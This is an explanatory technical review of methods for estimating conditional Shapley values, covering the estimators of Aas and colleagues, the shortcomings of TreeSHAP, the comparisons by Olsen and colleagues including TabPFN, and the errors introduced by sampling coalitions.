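The Gaussian estimator assumes that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. It estimates their means and covariances from the training data and uses them to compute the conditional mean and covariance of the unknown features given the known ones. It then draws the unknown features from the resulting distribution and averages the model's predictions over the draws.

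The Gaussian copula estimator drops the assumption that each single feature is Gaussian. A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. The estimator works in three steps:

1. Replace each value by the Gaussian value of the same rank. A bank balance higher than 97.7 per cent of the training balances becomes 2, because 97.7 per cent of a standard Gaussian lies below 2.
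2. Treat the transformed features as jointly Gaussian and draw the unknown ones. If a second feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the transformed balance, its draws center on 1.6.
3. Convert the draws back. A draw of 1.6 becomes the 94.5th percentile of the second feature's training values.

Skewed features therefore keep their skewed shape, but the dependence between them still has to follow the Gaussian pattern after the transformation.

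The empirical estimator assumes no particular distribution. It gives each training row a weight according to how closely the row matches the case on the known features. The distance between the case $x^*$ and row $i$, and the weight that follows from it, are

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S^* - x_S^i)^\top \Sigma_S^{-1} (x_S^* - x_S^i)}{|S|}}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the known features in the training data. The estimator combines the known values of the case with the unknown features of each row, runs the model on these combinations, and takes the weighted average of the predictions.

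The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how closely a row must match the case to get much weight. With one known feature, $D_i$ is the difference in standard deviations. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 away gets 0.01. A small bandwidth gives noisy estimates because they depend on few rows, while a large one includes rows that don't resemble the case. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the method becomes the original Kernel SHAP. Aas and colleagues tried a fixed value of 0.1 and also chose $\sigma$ with a version of the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for balancing fit against complexity. Using the criterion takes much more computing, whereas with a fixed bandwidth the combined method below takes about as long as the original Kernel SHAP.

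Close matches become rare as the number of known features grows. In the experiments, the empirical estimator did very well with few known features but worse than the Gaussian and copula estimators with more. Aas and colleagues therefore combined them, using the empirical estimator for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian or copula estimator for larger ones. With ten features, 175 of the 1,022 coalitions that need estimating have three features or fewer. Aas and colleagues chose the limit of three from experience, not by a formal procedure, so some of the combined method's advantage may come from tuning it to data like the test data.

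### The simulated data

With three features, the study crossed three feature distributions with two generating functions, for six experiments. The distributions were:

- Gaussian, with variance 1 and the same correlation between every pair of features, ranging from 0 to 0.98.
- Skewed and heavy-tailed, from the generalized hyperbolic family. One positive random number per case shifts and stretches all three features together, so a stronger skew also makes them more correlated.
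- Two-peaked, an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters whose centers range from close together to far apart. Within each cluster the correlation is 0.2.

One generating function was the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with a linear regression as the fitted model. The other was the sum of three step functions, one per feature, with XGBoost as the fitted model, an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout.

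Each experiment explained 1,000 test cases in ten batches of 100. For each batch, the team drew 2,000 new training cases and refitted the model, so that the results did not depend on the quirks of one training set. Every estimator could use 1,000 samples per coalition and test case.

Three experiments used ten features. Two had Gaussian features, one with a linear function and one with step functions. The third used step functions and skewed, heavy-tailed features, which the team designed to resemble a real bank dataset. The tenth feature had no direct influence on the outcome in any of them.

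With three features, the true Shapley values were computed by numerical integration. With ten features, the integrals have up to nine dimensions, so the values were computed from Monte Carlo draws from the true conditional distribution.

Besides the MAE, the study reported a skill score, which compares a method $q$ with the original Kernel SHAP:

$$\text{Skill}(q) = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE}(q)}{\text{MAE}(\text{original})}.$$

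A perfect method scores 1, a method as accurate as the original Kernel SHAP scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The score makes experiments with different units easier to compare, but a method with a high score can still have a large error if the original's error was much larger.

### Results with three features

With Gaussian features and the linear model, the original Kernel SHAP worked well when the features were independent. Once the correlation passed 0.05, every other method outperformed it. The Gaussian estimator was generally the most accurate, as expected because the features were Gaussian.

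On the skewed data, all the new methods again beat the original Kernel SHAP. The errors of the Gaussian and copula estimators fell as the skew increased, which Aas and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of the features' larger variance. Neither way of choosing the bandwidth was consistently better. The information criterion did better on Gaussian features with the linear model, while the fixed value of 0.1 did better on skewed features.

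The empirical estimators were the most accurate on the two-peaked data, especially when the clusters were far apart. At the widest separation, the first and third features have an overall correlation of 0.99, almost all of it due to the distance between the clusters. A single Gaussian applies this correlation to every case, so it greatly overstates how closely the features are related within a cluster, where their correlation is only 0.2. The empirical estimators avoid this error because they compare each case mainly with its neighbors.

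The ranking was much the same for the step functions. The best replacement therefore depended on how the features were distributed, which an analyst has to infer when working with real data.

### Ten features and the failure of TreeSHAP

With ten Gaussian features, the Gaussian estimator again did best in general, and the combined methods also did well. The skewed features separated the methods more clearly:

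| Estimator | MAE | Reported skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Kernel SHAP | 1.182 | 0.000 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 | 0.504 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 | 0.633 |
| Empirical, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.307 | 0.737 |
| Empirical with copula | 0.236 | 0.791 |
| Empirical with Gaussian | 0.199 | 0.821 |

The printed skill scores don't follow exactly from the printed averages, perhaps because the team averaged the scores over batches, but the ranking is the same either way. The Gaussian estimator beat the more flexible copula even though the features were clearly not Gaussian. Both combined methods beat the estimators they combine.

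TreeSHAP, which was designed for tree ensembles such as XGBoost models, was supposed to account for at least some of the dependence that Kernel SHAP ignores, so its results surprised Aas and colleagues. On skewed data with ten features, its error was practically the same as that of the original Kernel SHAP. With three features, it was slightly better than the original on Gaussian and skewed data and worse on two-peaked data. With ten Gaussian features, it was slightly better at low and medium correlations and worse at high ones.

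Much of this is due to how TreeSHAP moves through a tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that fits the case. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Suppose two yes-or-no features agree in 90 per cent of cases, each is "yes" half the time, and a tree splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$. If only $x_1$ is known to be "yes", TreeSHAP follows the "yes" branch. Of the training cases there, 90 per cent also have $x_2$ equal to "yes", so the weights at the second split are correct. If only $x_2$ is known to be "yes", TreeSHAP weights the two branches of the first split 50 to 50, although the correct weights are 90 to 10. In this example, TreeSHAP accounts for the dependence only when the tree splits on the known feature first.

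Later papers confirmed the problem. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) uses a small data set and decision tree to show that the algorithm doesn't compute the conditional expectation its developers said it did. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the splitting features are independent of the remaining ones. These results concern the original algorithm. Janzing and colleagues noted that by November 2019 the SHAP package had changed its tree explainer to use marginal expectations.

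### A check on bank data

Aas and colleagues also explained an XGBoost model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features summarizing a year of customers' bank transactions. There are no true Shapley values for such data, so in the 2021 version they checked whether each method drew realistic feature values. They fixed the highest balance on a customer's checking account and drew the lowest balance. The original Kernel SHAP produced combinations far outside the range of the training data, while the combined empirical and Gaussian method stayed inside it. When the known feature was almost uncorrelated with the others, the two methods' draws were about equally realistic.

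The choice of method could reverse an explanation. In one example from the preprint, the group of features that raised a customer's predicted default risk the most under the combined method lowered it the most under the original. The realistic draws are good evidence that the combined method comes closer to the conditional values, but they aren't evidence against the marginal definition, which ignores the dependence between known and unknown features by design.

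### Categorical features and vine copulas

The Gaussian and copula estimators need numerical features, but many data sets also contain categorical ones, such as car type. One-hot encoding can replace a feature that has $L$ categories with $L-1$ yes-or-no features, but the added features multiply the number of coalitions.

Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, proposed a method that handles categories directly. For each coalition, it fits a tree that predicts the unknown features from the known ones. The tree splits on a known feature only if a significance test finds that the unknown features depend on it. To explain a case, the method draws the unknown features from the training rows in the same leaf as the case. If the tests find no dependence, the tree never splits, and the method draws from the whole training set,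 as Kernel SHAP does.

To simulate mixed data, Redelmeier and colleagues drew four correlated Gaussian features and cut two of them into four categories each. They fitted a linear model, which let them compute the true conditional Shapley values by numerical integration. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional inference trees had an MAE of 0.0917, compared with 0.6505 for the method that assumes independent features. But the Gaussian estimator with one-hot encoding was more accurate than the trees at correlations from 0.1 to 0.5, and the empirical estimator was slightly more accurate at 0.8. Redelmeier and colleagues expected the trees to do relatively better with more categorical features, where one-hot encoding also becomes too slow.

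In 2021 the Oslo group also replaced the single Gaussian copula with vine copulas, which build a joint distribution from many two-feature copulas. Each pair can then have its own form of dependence, such as one that is stronger among high values than among low ones. The group drew ten features from the skewed Burr distribution and explained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Some of the vine methods assumed no particular form of dependence for the pairs. With 10,000 training cases and the strongest dependence, the best of these had about 20 per cent of the error of the best earlier method.

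The simulation suited vines because a vine copula can represent the Burr distribution exactly. Vines that assumed the correct form for every pair were slightly more accurate still, but an analyst with real data would rarely know that form. With only 100 training cases the vines had little or no advantage, and even the faster versions took about ten times as long as the Gaussian copula.

### Whether the test was fair to Kernel SHAP

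Anyone who prefers marginal Shapley values can object that the original Kernel SHAP lost because Aas and colleagues scored it against conditional ones.

The linear experiment with three Gaussian features shows how much this matters, because both kinds of value have a formula there. The marginal value of the first feature is $x_1$. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the conditional value is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{\rho\,(3 + 2\rho)}{6(1+\rho)}\,(2x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

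The second term, the difference between the definitions, has an average size of 0.05 at a correlation of 0.05, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.23 at 0.9. It shrinks at high correlations because the three features become nearly equal, which leaves little credit to move between them. At a correlation of 0.5, the true conditional values have an average size of about 1.0, so Kernel SHAP would be off by almost a third of that even with unlimited data. Nearly all of its measured error comes from the difference between the definitions, so the experiment shows very little about how well it estimates marginal values.

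The test is still fair by Lundberg and Lee's own conditional definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) listed feature independence only as an optional assumption that simplifies the calculation. Kernel SHAP did not give the quantity defined in that paper when features were correlated, and Aas and colleagues measured how far off the result could be.

The paper's wording softened after the dispute over definitions began. The preprint warns that with highly dependent features Kernel SHAP "may give a completely wrong answer". The journal version says it "may not give a correct answer" and attributes the problem to predictions made on unrepresentative data. It also acknowledges that Kernel SHAP produces interventional values, and mentions the argument that the right type of Shapley value depends on the application. The simulation results are the same in both versions.

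The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the Gaussian, copula, empirical and combined estimators, since all of them estimate conditional values. It also doesn't apply to the tested version of TreeSHAP, whose developers presented it as a way to compute the conditional expectation.

The group's software now includes the original method, called the independence approach, as a baseline. *shapr* (2025), the paper on the current version of the package, advises against using this approach to estimate conditional values. Olsen and colleagues also describe it as biased for that purpose in their later comparison of estimators.

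## Estimators of conditional Shapley values compared, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, researchers had proposed many estimators of conditional Shapley values, but Olsen and colleagues knew of no thorough comparison of the main kinds. They posted one that May, and the journal version, *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (2024), followed nine months later. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen repeated one of its simulations to add TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions for a new table without retraining, to the comparison. They kept the same design and measure of error, so their study extends the earlier experiment.

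### Two routes to v(S)

An estimator can reach $v(S)$ by simulation or by regression.

Kernel SHAP and the Gaussian, copula and empirical estimators all use simulation, filling in the unknown features and averaging the model's predictions. So do generative estimators, which learn the conditional distributions from the data without assuming a formula for them. The two in the comparison are the conditional inference trees of Redelmeier and colleagues and a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that the comparison's own team had adapted for the purpose in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021).

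The autoencoder learns to fill in randomly hidden features in its training rows. An encoder converts the visible features into a Gaussian distribution over a few latent variables, and a decoder converts each draw from that distribution into a distribution for the hidden features. A second encoder, which receives the whole row, guides the first during training and is not used afterwards. Drawing the latent variables many times produces a mixture of Gaussians, which can approximate any smooth density. One network handles every coalition, whereas the tree method needs a new tree for each.

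Regression avoids drawing the unknown features at all. The constant that minimizes an average squared error is the mean, so

$$v(S) = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - c)^2 \mid x_S = x_S^*\bigr].$$

Any regression that predicts $f(x)$ from the features in $S$ by least squares therefore estimates $v(S)$. The analyst keeps only the columns in $S$ of the training data and fits the regression to the model's predictions instead of the observed outcomes. In the earlier example, where $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, regressing the predictions on $x_1$ alone gives a slope of 2.8 in a large sample, so the estimate at $x_1 = 1$ is 2.8, which equals the conditional $v(\{1\})$.

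Separate regression fits one such model per coalition, which means 254 models for eight features. Olsen and colleagues tried five types in the main comparison:

- linear regression
- generalized additive models, which add up one smooth curve per feature
- projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the features
- random forests
- CatBoost, a form of boosted decision trees.

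Surrogate regression trains a single model for all coalitions. Each training row appears once per coalition, with zeros in place of the unknown features and extra columns that mark which features are unknown. With three features and the coalition $\{1,3\}$, the row $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ becomes $(x_1, 0, x_3, 0, 1, 0)$. The last three entries let the model distinguish a real zero from an unknown feature. A training set of 1,000 rows grows to 254,000 rows with eight features and to more than 65 million with sixteen. Two neural networks in the comparison, one from Frye and colleagues and one new, avoid building the full table by picking coalitions at random during training.

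### The simulations

All the main simulations use the setup described earlier, with eight Gaussian features, 1,000 training cases, 250 test cases and four values of $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9. When $\rho = 0.9$, the correlation falls from 0.9 between neighboring features to 0.48 between the first and last.

The generating functions start with a plain weighted sum, which Olsen and colleagues call a sanity check. They then add two or four products of features. In another series they replace three of the linear terms, and then all eight, by cosines, and finally add interactions to the cosines. The version that Olsen and Christensen reused is

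$$\beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8}\beta_j\cos(x_j) + 0.8\,g(x_1,x_2) - g(x_3,x_4), \qquad g(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + a^2b.$$

The fitted model had the same form as the generating function, so it was a linear regression in the first series and, in the second, a generalized additive model with interaction terms where needed. The simulation-based estimators used 250 draws for each coalition and test case.

### Which methods won on Gaussian data

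Olsen and colleagues show the errors as box plots and draw conclusions about how the methods rank. In the table, "parametric" covers the Gaussian, copula and generalized hyperbolic estimators, all of which can represent Gaussian data.

| Generating function | Most accurate when features are correlated | Best of the methods that assume no distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Separate linear regression | Separate linear regression |
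| Linear with products | Parametric | Separate projection pursuit |
| Three cosines, five linear terms | Parametric | Separate additive models |
| Eight cosines | Parametric | Generative at 0.3 and 0.5, separate additive or projection pursuit at 0.9 |
| Eight cosines with interactions | Parametric | Generative at low correlation, separate projection pursuit at 0.9 |

The form of $v(S)$ explains the regression results. With Gaussian features and a linear model, $v(S)$ is linear in the known features, so a separate linear regression for each coalition has the right form and few coefficients to estimate. A single surrogate linear regression has the wrong form because it gives a feature the same slope in every coalition. For $2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the slope of $x_1$ should be 2.8 when $x_2$ is unknown and 2 when it is known. With independent features, the slopes don't change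 between coalitions, and surrogate linear regression was one of the two best methods.

A product such as $x_1x_2$ defeats the separate linear regression too. If only $x_1$ is known and its correlation with $x_2$ is $\rho$, the expected product is $\rho x_1^2$, which is a curve. An additive model can fit that curve, but it cannot fit the product itself when both features are known. Projection pursuit can, because

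$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2,$$

which is a sum of curves of weighted sums.

Separate regressions also improved relative to the other methods as the correlation rose. Olsen and colleagues attribute this to the regression problems becoming easier. When features are highly correlated, the known features nearly determine the rest, so the predictions scatter less around $v(S)$.

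With independent features, conditional inference trees were the best or among the best methods on the linear functions and the function with three cosines. With no dependence to detect, the trees mostly sample as the original Kernel SHAP does, and Kernel SHAP performed almost as well. When features were highly correlated, Kernel SHAP was often the worst method.

The ranking of the estimators hardly changed when Olsen and colleagues used 100, 5,000 or sometimes 20,000 training observations, although ignoring dependence did relatively less harm with only 100, which are too few to learn the dependence well. The ranking also changed little when they explained a projection pursuit model or a random forest instead of the additive model, but for the random forest, separate CatBoost overtook separate projection pursuit. They therefore recommend a smooth regression when the fitted model is smooth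 and a tree-based regression when it is tree-based. The differences in MAE behind this advice were tiny in the simulations, and real data support it better. The team also tuned most of the regressions by cross-validation but left the parametric and generative methods at their default settings, which gave the regressions an advantage.

### The same cases are hard for every method

The average error hides how errors vary between test cases. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) exam​ined individual test cases in the simulation with cosines and two interactions, at $\rho = 0.5$, and found that all methods had large errors on largely the same cases, those farthest from the center of the training data.

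Flexible methods have few similar cases to learn from when a case lies far from the average. Even the Gaussian estimator, whose assumption is correct, was less accurate for these cases. Part of the reason is that it estimates the mean of an unknown feature from how far the known values lie from their averages, so any error in the estimated correlation is multiplied by that distance. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.52, the mean is off by 0.02 for a case one standard deviation from the average and by 0.06 for a case three standard deviations away. Predictions far from the average also have larger Shapley values, so the absolute errors can be larger. Olsen adds that most methods still identified the influential features in the three cases he plotted, so a rough ranking may be usable even when the estimates are too inaccurate for further calculations.

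### When the estimator matches the simulation

The parametric estimators win on Gaussian data partly because the simulation design favors them. They estimate only means, covariances and perhaps a few more parameters, while a neural network or a set of trees must learn the shape of the distribution from 1,000 rows. In *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the simulations with features from the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution. They varied one parameter to move the average correlation between 0.25 and 0.80.

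The Gaussian and copula estimators did worse. An estimator that assumes Burr features was now the most accurate, and the generalized hyperbolic estimator also did well although its assumption was wrong. Among the methods outside the parametric group, the variational autoencoder was generally the best, except on the simpler functions without interactions, where separate additive and projection pursuit regressions often beat it. When Olsen and Christensen switched to Burr features in their own simulation, the parametric methods again did notably worse.

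So the Burr simulations shifted the advantage from one estimator to another. The autoencoder's result is more useful to an analyst who doesn't know the distribution, because the autoencoder wasn't given the true distribution in either case. Olsen and colleagues similarly recommend a parametric estimator when its assumption is at least nearly correct, and otherwise a generative method or a separate regression that resembles the fitted model.

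### The cost of an explanation

The Gaussian estimator took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions of the additive model with interactions. Nearly all of that time was spent running the fitted model, which the estimator calls 15,875,000 times (250 test cases × 254 coalitions × 250 draws). The same number of calls to a linear model takes about three seconds.

A regression method calls the fitted model only once per training row, and most of its running time goes to training. Separate projection pursuit took 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 cases in half a second, about 4,440 times faster per explanation than the Gaussian estimator. Separate random forests took almost an hour because tuning them required fitting 12,192 forests. The two surrogate neural networks took about 7.5 and 14 hours. Training a well-tuned network separately for each coalition would take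 far longer still, and TabPFN removes this obstacle.

### TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. A user gives it a whole training table, including the target column, along with the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions in a single pass. Its weights do not change. It infers the relationship between the features and the target from the rows in its input, which is called in-context learning.

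Olsen and Christensen estimate $v(S)$ by giving TabPFN only the training data columns in $S$, with the fitted model's predictions as the target. TabPFN's predictions for the test cases are the estimates. They repeat this for every coalition, so TabPFN works as a separate regression method that needs no training or tuning.

TabPFN was also tested as a surrogate, using its built-in handling of missing values. The direct version, with a complete training table and blanks only in the test cases, performed poorly, probably because the synthetic tables used in pre-training rarely had entire columns missing. The augmented version puts blanks in the training rows as well. TabPFN 2.5 accepts about 50,000 rows by default, which leaves 197 for each of the 254 coalitions. Running it separately for each coalition size allows more rows per coalition, for example 714 for each of the 70 coalitions with four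 features. That variant was the most accurate surrogate method at every correlation.

In the simulation with cosines and interactions, TabPFN was the most accurate of both the separate regressions and the surrogates. The parametric estimators were more accurate still, helped by the data being Gaussian. The generative estimators did better than TabPFN at correlations of 0 and 0.3, though only slightly at 0.3, and worse at 0.5 and 0.9. Simpler regressions did worse than TabPFN because they could not capture the interactions.

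By default, TabPFN averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs. Using one pass did not meaningfully reduce accuracy in the simulation, and it cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds on a graphics processor. The earlier methods ran on an ordinary processor, so their times are only roughly comparable.

TabPFN did worse when the fitted model was a random forest, the only non-smooth model in these simulations. A forest's predictions jump at the split points of its trees, and a tree-based regression can reproduce these jumps more easily than a smooth regression can.

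Another 2026 network for tabular data produces Shapley estimates along with its predictions. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.963 between these estimates and those of Kernel SHAP, with the network taking 0.06 seconds and Kernel SHAP 610. Kernel SHAP's output is also an estimate, so this result shows that the network is a fast substitute for Kernel SHAP, but not how close either is to the true values.

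### Scoring estimators on real data

For real data, both teams use the substitute for the MAE that Frye and colleagues proposed, under the name $\text{MSE}_v$. It averages the squared gap between $f(x)$ and $\hat v(S)$ over test cases and over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. To see why this score splits into two parts, add and subtract the true $v$ and square:

$$(f - \hat v)^2 = (f - v)^2 + (v - \hat v)^2 + 2(f - v)(v - \hat v).$$

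We average over all cases that share the same known values $x_S$. Both $v$ and $\hat v$ depend only on those values, so $v - \hat v$ is constant within the group. The average of $f - v$ is zero because $v$ is the group's mean prediction. The last term therefore averages to zero, which leaves the estimator's squared error plus the average of $(f - v)^2$, the scatter of the predictions around $v$. No estimator can reduce that scatter, because it comes from the unknown features.

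For example, if the model is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the features have a correlation of 0.8, the true value for the coalition containing only $x_1$ is $2.8x_1$, and the prediction varies around it with a variance of 0.36. A perfect estimator therefore scores 0.36. An estimator that ignores the correlation returns $2x_1$ and scores 1.00, which is 0.36 plus a squared error of 0.64. From the two scores alone, a reader could tell which estimator was better and by how much, but not that the better one was perfect.

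$\text{MSE}_v$ also measures error in the coalition values rather than in the Shapley values computed from them, where errors can cancel. With two features, if an estimator overestimates $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ by the same amount, both Shapley values are still correct, but the score gets worse. The score also weights all coalitions equally, while Shapley's formula does not. With eight features, $v(\{1\})$ has a weight of 1/8 in the first feature's Shapley value, and the value of each four-feature coalition containing that feature has a weight of 1/280.

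These objections mattered little in the simulations, where the true Shapley values are known. Olsen and colleagues computed both $\text{MSE}_v$ and MAE and found a fairly strong linear relationship between them. The two measures gave similar but not identical rankings. This was tested on simulated data with eight features, so similar agreement on other data is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed.

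### Abalone, wine and income

The task in the Abalone data set is to predict the age of 4,177 sea snails from their size and weight. The seven continuous features are skewed and have an average correlation of 0.89. The fitted model is a projection pursuit regression. The table shows selected results. TabPFN was timed on a GPU and the other methods on a CPU.

| Estimator | $\text{MSE}_v$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
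| TabPFN, separate, eight passes | 1.135 | 2 minutes |
| TabPFN, surrogate by coalition size, eight passes | 1.163 | 64 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 2 minutes |
| Surrogate neural network (Olsen and colleagues) | 1.169 | 94 hours |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 2.6 hours |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 15 minutes |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 4 minutes |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 8 minutes |
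| Empirical | 1.540 | 4 minutes |
| Separate linear regression | 1.684 | 0.3 seconds |
| Burr | 5.640 | 5 minutes |
| Features treated as independent | 8.679 | 1 minute |

The Gaussian estimator was hard to beat in the simulations but ranks in the middle here. The Burr estimator does much worse, although abalone measurements are positive and skewed, like the simulated data on which it did best. Its results on simulated data that matched its assumptions were a very poor guide to its performance elsewhere. The method in the last row estimates marginal values, so its high score is expected.

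Small gaps between scores in the table mean little. Olsen and colleagues retrained their neural network ten times from different random starting weights, and the scores averaged 1.178 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The network, the autoencoder and projection pursuit therefore score about the same. The autoencoder's 1.182 is also its best result from five different lengths of training, which gave scores from 1.182 to 1.340. TabPFN's lead of 0.034 over projection pursuit is harder to attribute to this kind of random variation. The lead also does not come from earlier training on the same data, because the top-scoring version was trained only on synthetic tables.

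The size of the improvement is unclear. On a version of the data that includes the animals' sex, Olsen and Christensen report a gain of 3.3 per cent over the best earlier method, but this is a percentage of $\text{MSE}_v$, which includes the unknown scatter. If the scatter in the seven-feature data were 1.10, TabPFN's squared error would be 0.035 and that of projection pursuit 0.069, about twice as much. If it were 0.60, the errors would be almost equal, at 0.535 and 0.569.

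On data about Portuguese red wines, where the fitted model is a random forest, separate regressions using random forests scored 0.071. The TabPFN versions used as separate regressions scored between 0.129 and 0.145, and the worst did no better than treating the features as independent, which also scored 0.145. Because the scatter is the same for every estimator, even the best TabPFN version has a squared error 0.058 larger than that of the random forests. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than the tree-based methods on models of this kind, which seems too mild for this data set.

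The description better fits the largest data set, which contains census records with 14 features. A CatBoost model fitted to these records predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Separate CatBoost regressions scored 0.026 after 35 days of CPU time, while TabPFN 2.5 with a single pass scored 0.029 in under 11 hours on a GPU.

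## Errors from sampling when there are many features

Most of the simulations so far had ten features or fewer, so the estimators could use every coalition. There are 1,024 coalitions with ten features, 1,048,576 with twenty and 1,073,741,824 with thirty. If computing each $v(S)$ takes a millisecond, an exact explanation of one prediction takes a second with ten features, 17 minutes with twenty and 12 days with thirty. Software for larger problems therefore evaluates only a sample of the coalitions, and it often also estimates each $v(S)$ from a limited number of random draws. Both shortcuts add random error, even when the estimator uses the right value function.

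### From a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions

Kernel SHAP fits a regression in which each coalition is one data point with kernel weight $k(M,S)$. It models the coalition's value as $v(\emptyset)$ plus the sum of its members' credits $\phi_j$. The constraint $\sum_j \phi_j = v(\{1,\dots,M\}) - v(\emptyset)$ can replace the infinite weights on the empty and full coalitions, so the regression needs only the other coalitions as data points.

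In the two-feature example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional $v(\{1\})$ is 2.8 and $v(\{2\})$ is −2.6. These add up to 0.2, but the credits must add up to 1. The two coalitions have equal weights, so the best fit adds half of the missing 0.8 to each value. This gives 3.2 and −2.2, the same as Shapley's formula.

With more features, the kernel weights favor very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has 0.0014. The 20 coalitions with one or nine features have 39 per cent of the total weight, although they are only 2 per cent of the 1,022 coalitions in the regression.

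To avoid evaluating them all, Kernel SHAP draws $m$ coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, write the sampled problem as

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(v(S_i) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S_i}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,$$

with the same constraint. The weights don't appear in this sum because they now determine how often each coalition turns up in the sample. The solution approaches the Shapley values as $m$ grows. With a small $m$ it depends on which coalitions happen to be in the sample, and with too few different ones the equations may not have a unique solution.

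If the sample in the two-feature example contains only $\{1\}$, the regression returns 2.8 and −1.8, each off by 0.4. The estimate of $v(\{1\})$ is exact here, so the whole error comes from leaving out $\{2\}$. An additive game, where every coalition's value is the sum of its members' credits, would have no such error, because any sample large enough to determine the credits would give the right ones.

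### Noise inside a single v(S)

Random draws add error even when an estimator uses every coalition. Suppose it computes $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ in the same example by averaging 100 predictions each. When $x_1$ is known, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6, so their average has a standard error of 0.06. When only $x_2$ is known, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the standard error 0.12. Shapley's formula gives each of these coalition values a weight of one half in $\phi_1$, so

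$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_1) = \tfrac12\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.067.$$

The table compares this with an estimator that draws the unknown feature from its marginal distribution. The true conditional value is 3.2.

| Draws per coalition | Conditional draws: mean and standard error of $\hat\phi_1$ | Marginal draws: mean and standard error of $\hat\phi_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 ± 0.067 | 2.0 ± 0.112 |
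| 10,000 | 3.2 ± 0.0067 | 2.0 ± 0.0112 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 ± 0.00067 | 2.0 ± 0.00112 |

The marginal and conditional values differ by 1.2 in every row. At 100 draws, this difference is already 18 times the standard error of the conditional estimator.

### Two million regressions for 21 features

*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) compares results from evaluating all 2,097,152 coalitions of 21 features with results from a method that samples coalitions. Aanes simulated 1,000 rows of 22 Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlations between 0.2 and 0.3. One variable served as the outcome and the other 21 as features. Aanes then fitted a linear regression and explained its first 100 predictions.

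All the methods in this comparison estimate $v(S)$ by separate linear regression. Programs normally fit these regressions one by one or a few at a time. Aanes stacks them into one enormous system of equations in which each regression has its own block. Nearly all the entries are zero, so software for sparse matrices can solve the system quickly. There are three versions, which differ in how they remove the features outside $S$:

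- The exact method deletes their coefficients from the equations.
- The diagonal correction method keeps the coefficients but adds a huge number to their diagonal entries, which pushes them almost to zero.
- The projection method removes them with a projection matrix and then adds a small number to the diagonal, so that the system has a unique solution.

The sampling uses shapr's iterative method, which adds coalitions in batches, estimates the remaining variance by resampling, and stops when the variance is small enough.

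| Method | Coalitions | Median absolute error against the exact method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2,097,152 | – | 2.2 minutes |
| Projection | 2,097,152 | 0.00000019 | 2.5 minutes |
| Diagonal correction | 2,097,152 | 0.00000012 | 1.4 minutes |
| shapr, iterative | 200 | 0.000083 | 6.5 seconds |

The iterative method used about one coalition in 10,000. If all the correlations were exactly 0.25, the Shapley values would have an average size of about 0.07, so the method's median error is roughly 0.1 per cent of a typical value. The estimates for one feature agreed noticeably less well, which the median does not show.

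This design is probably easy for a sampling method. When all the correlations and coefficients are equal, $v(S)$ for coalitions of a given size is a constant times the sum of their feature values, so the method has to estimate little more than how that constant changes with size. Sampling did less well on real data from the World Health Organization, with 16 features and life expectancy as the outcome. The iterative method used 2,744 of 65,536 coalitions and took 16 minutes. Its median error was 0.038 years, or about two weeks, measured against shapr's own calculation with every coalition, which took 131 minutes. The exact method took 1.1 minutes and matched shapr's full calculation almost perfectly.

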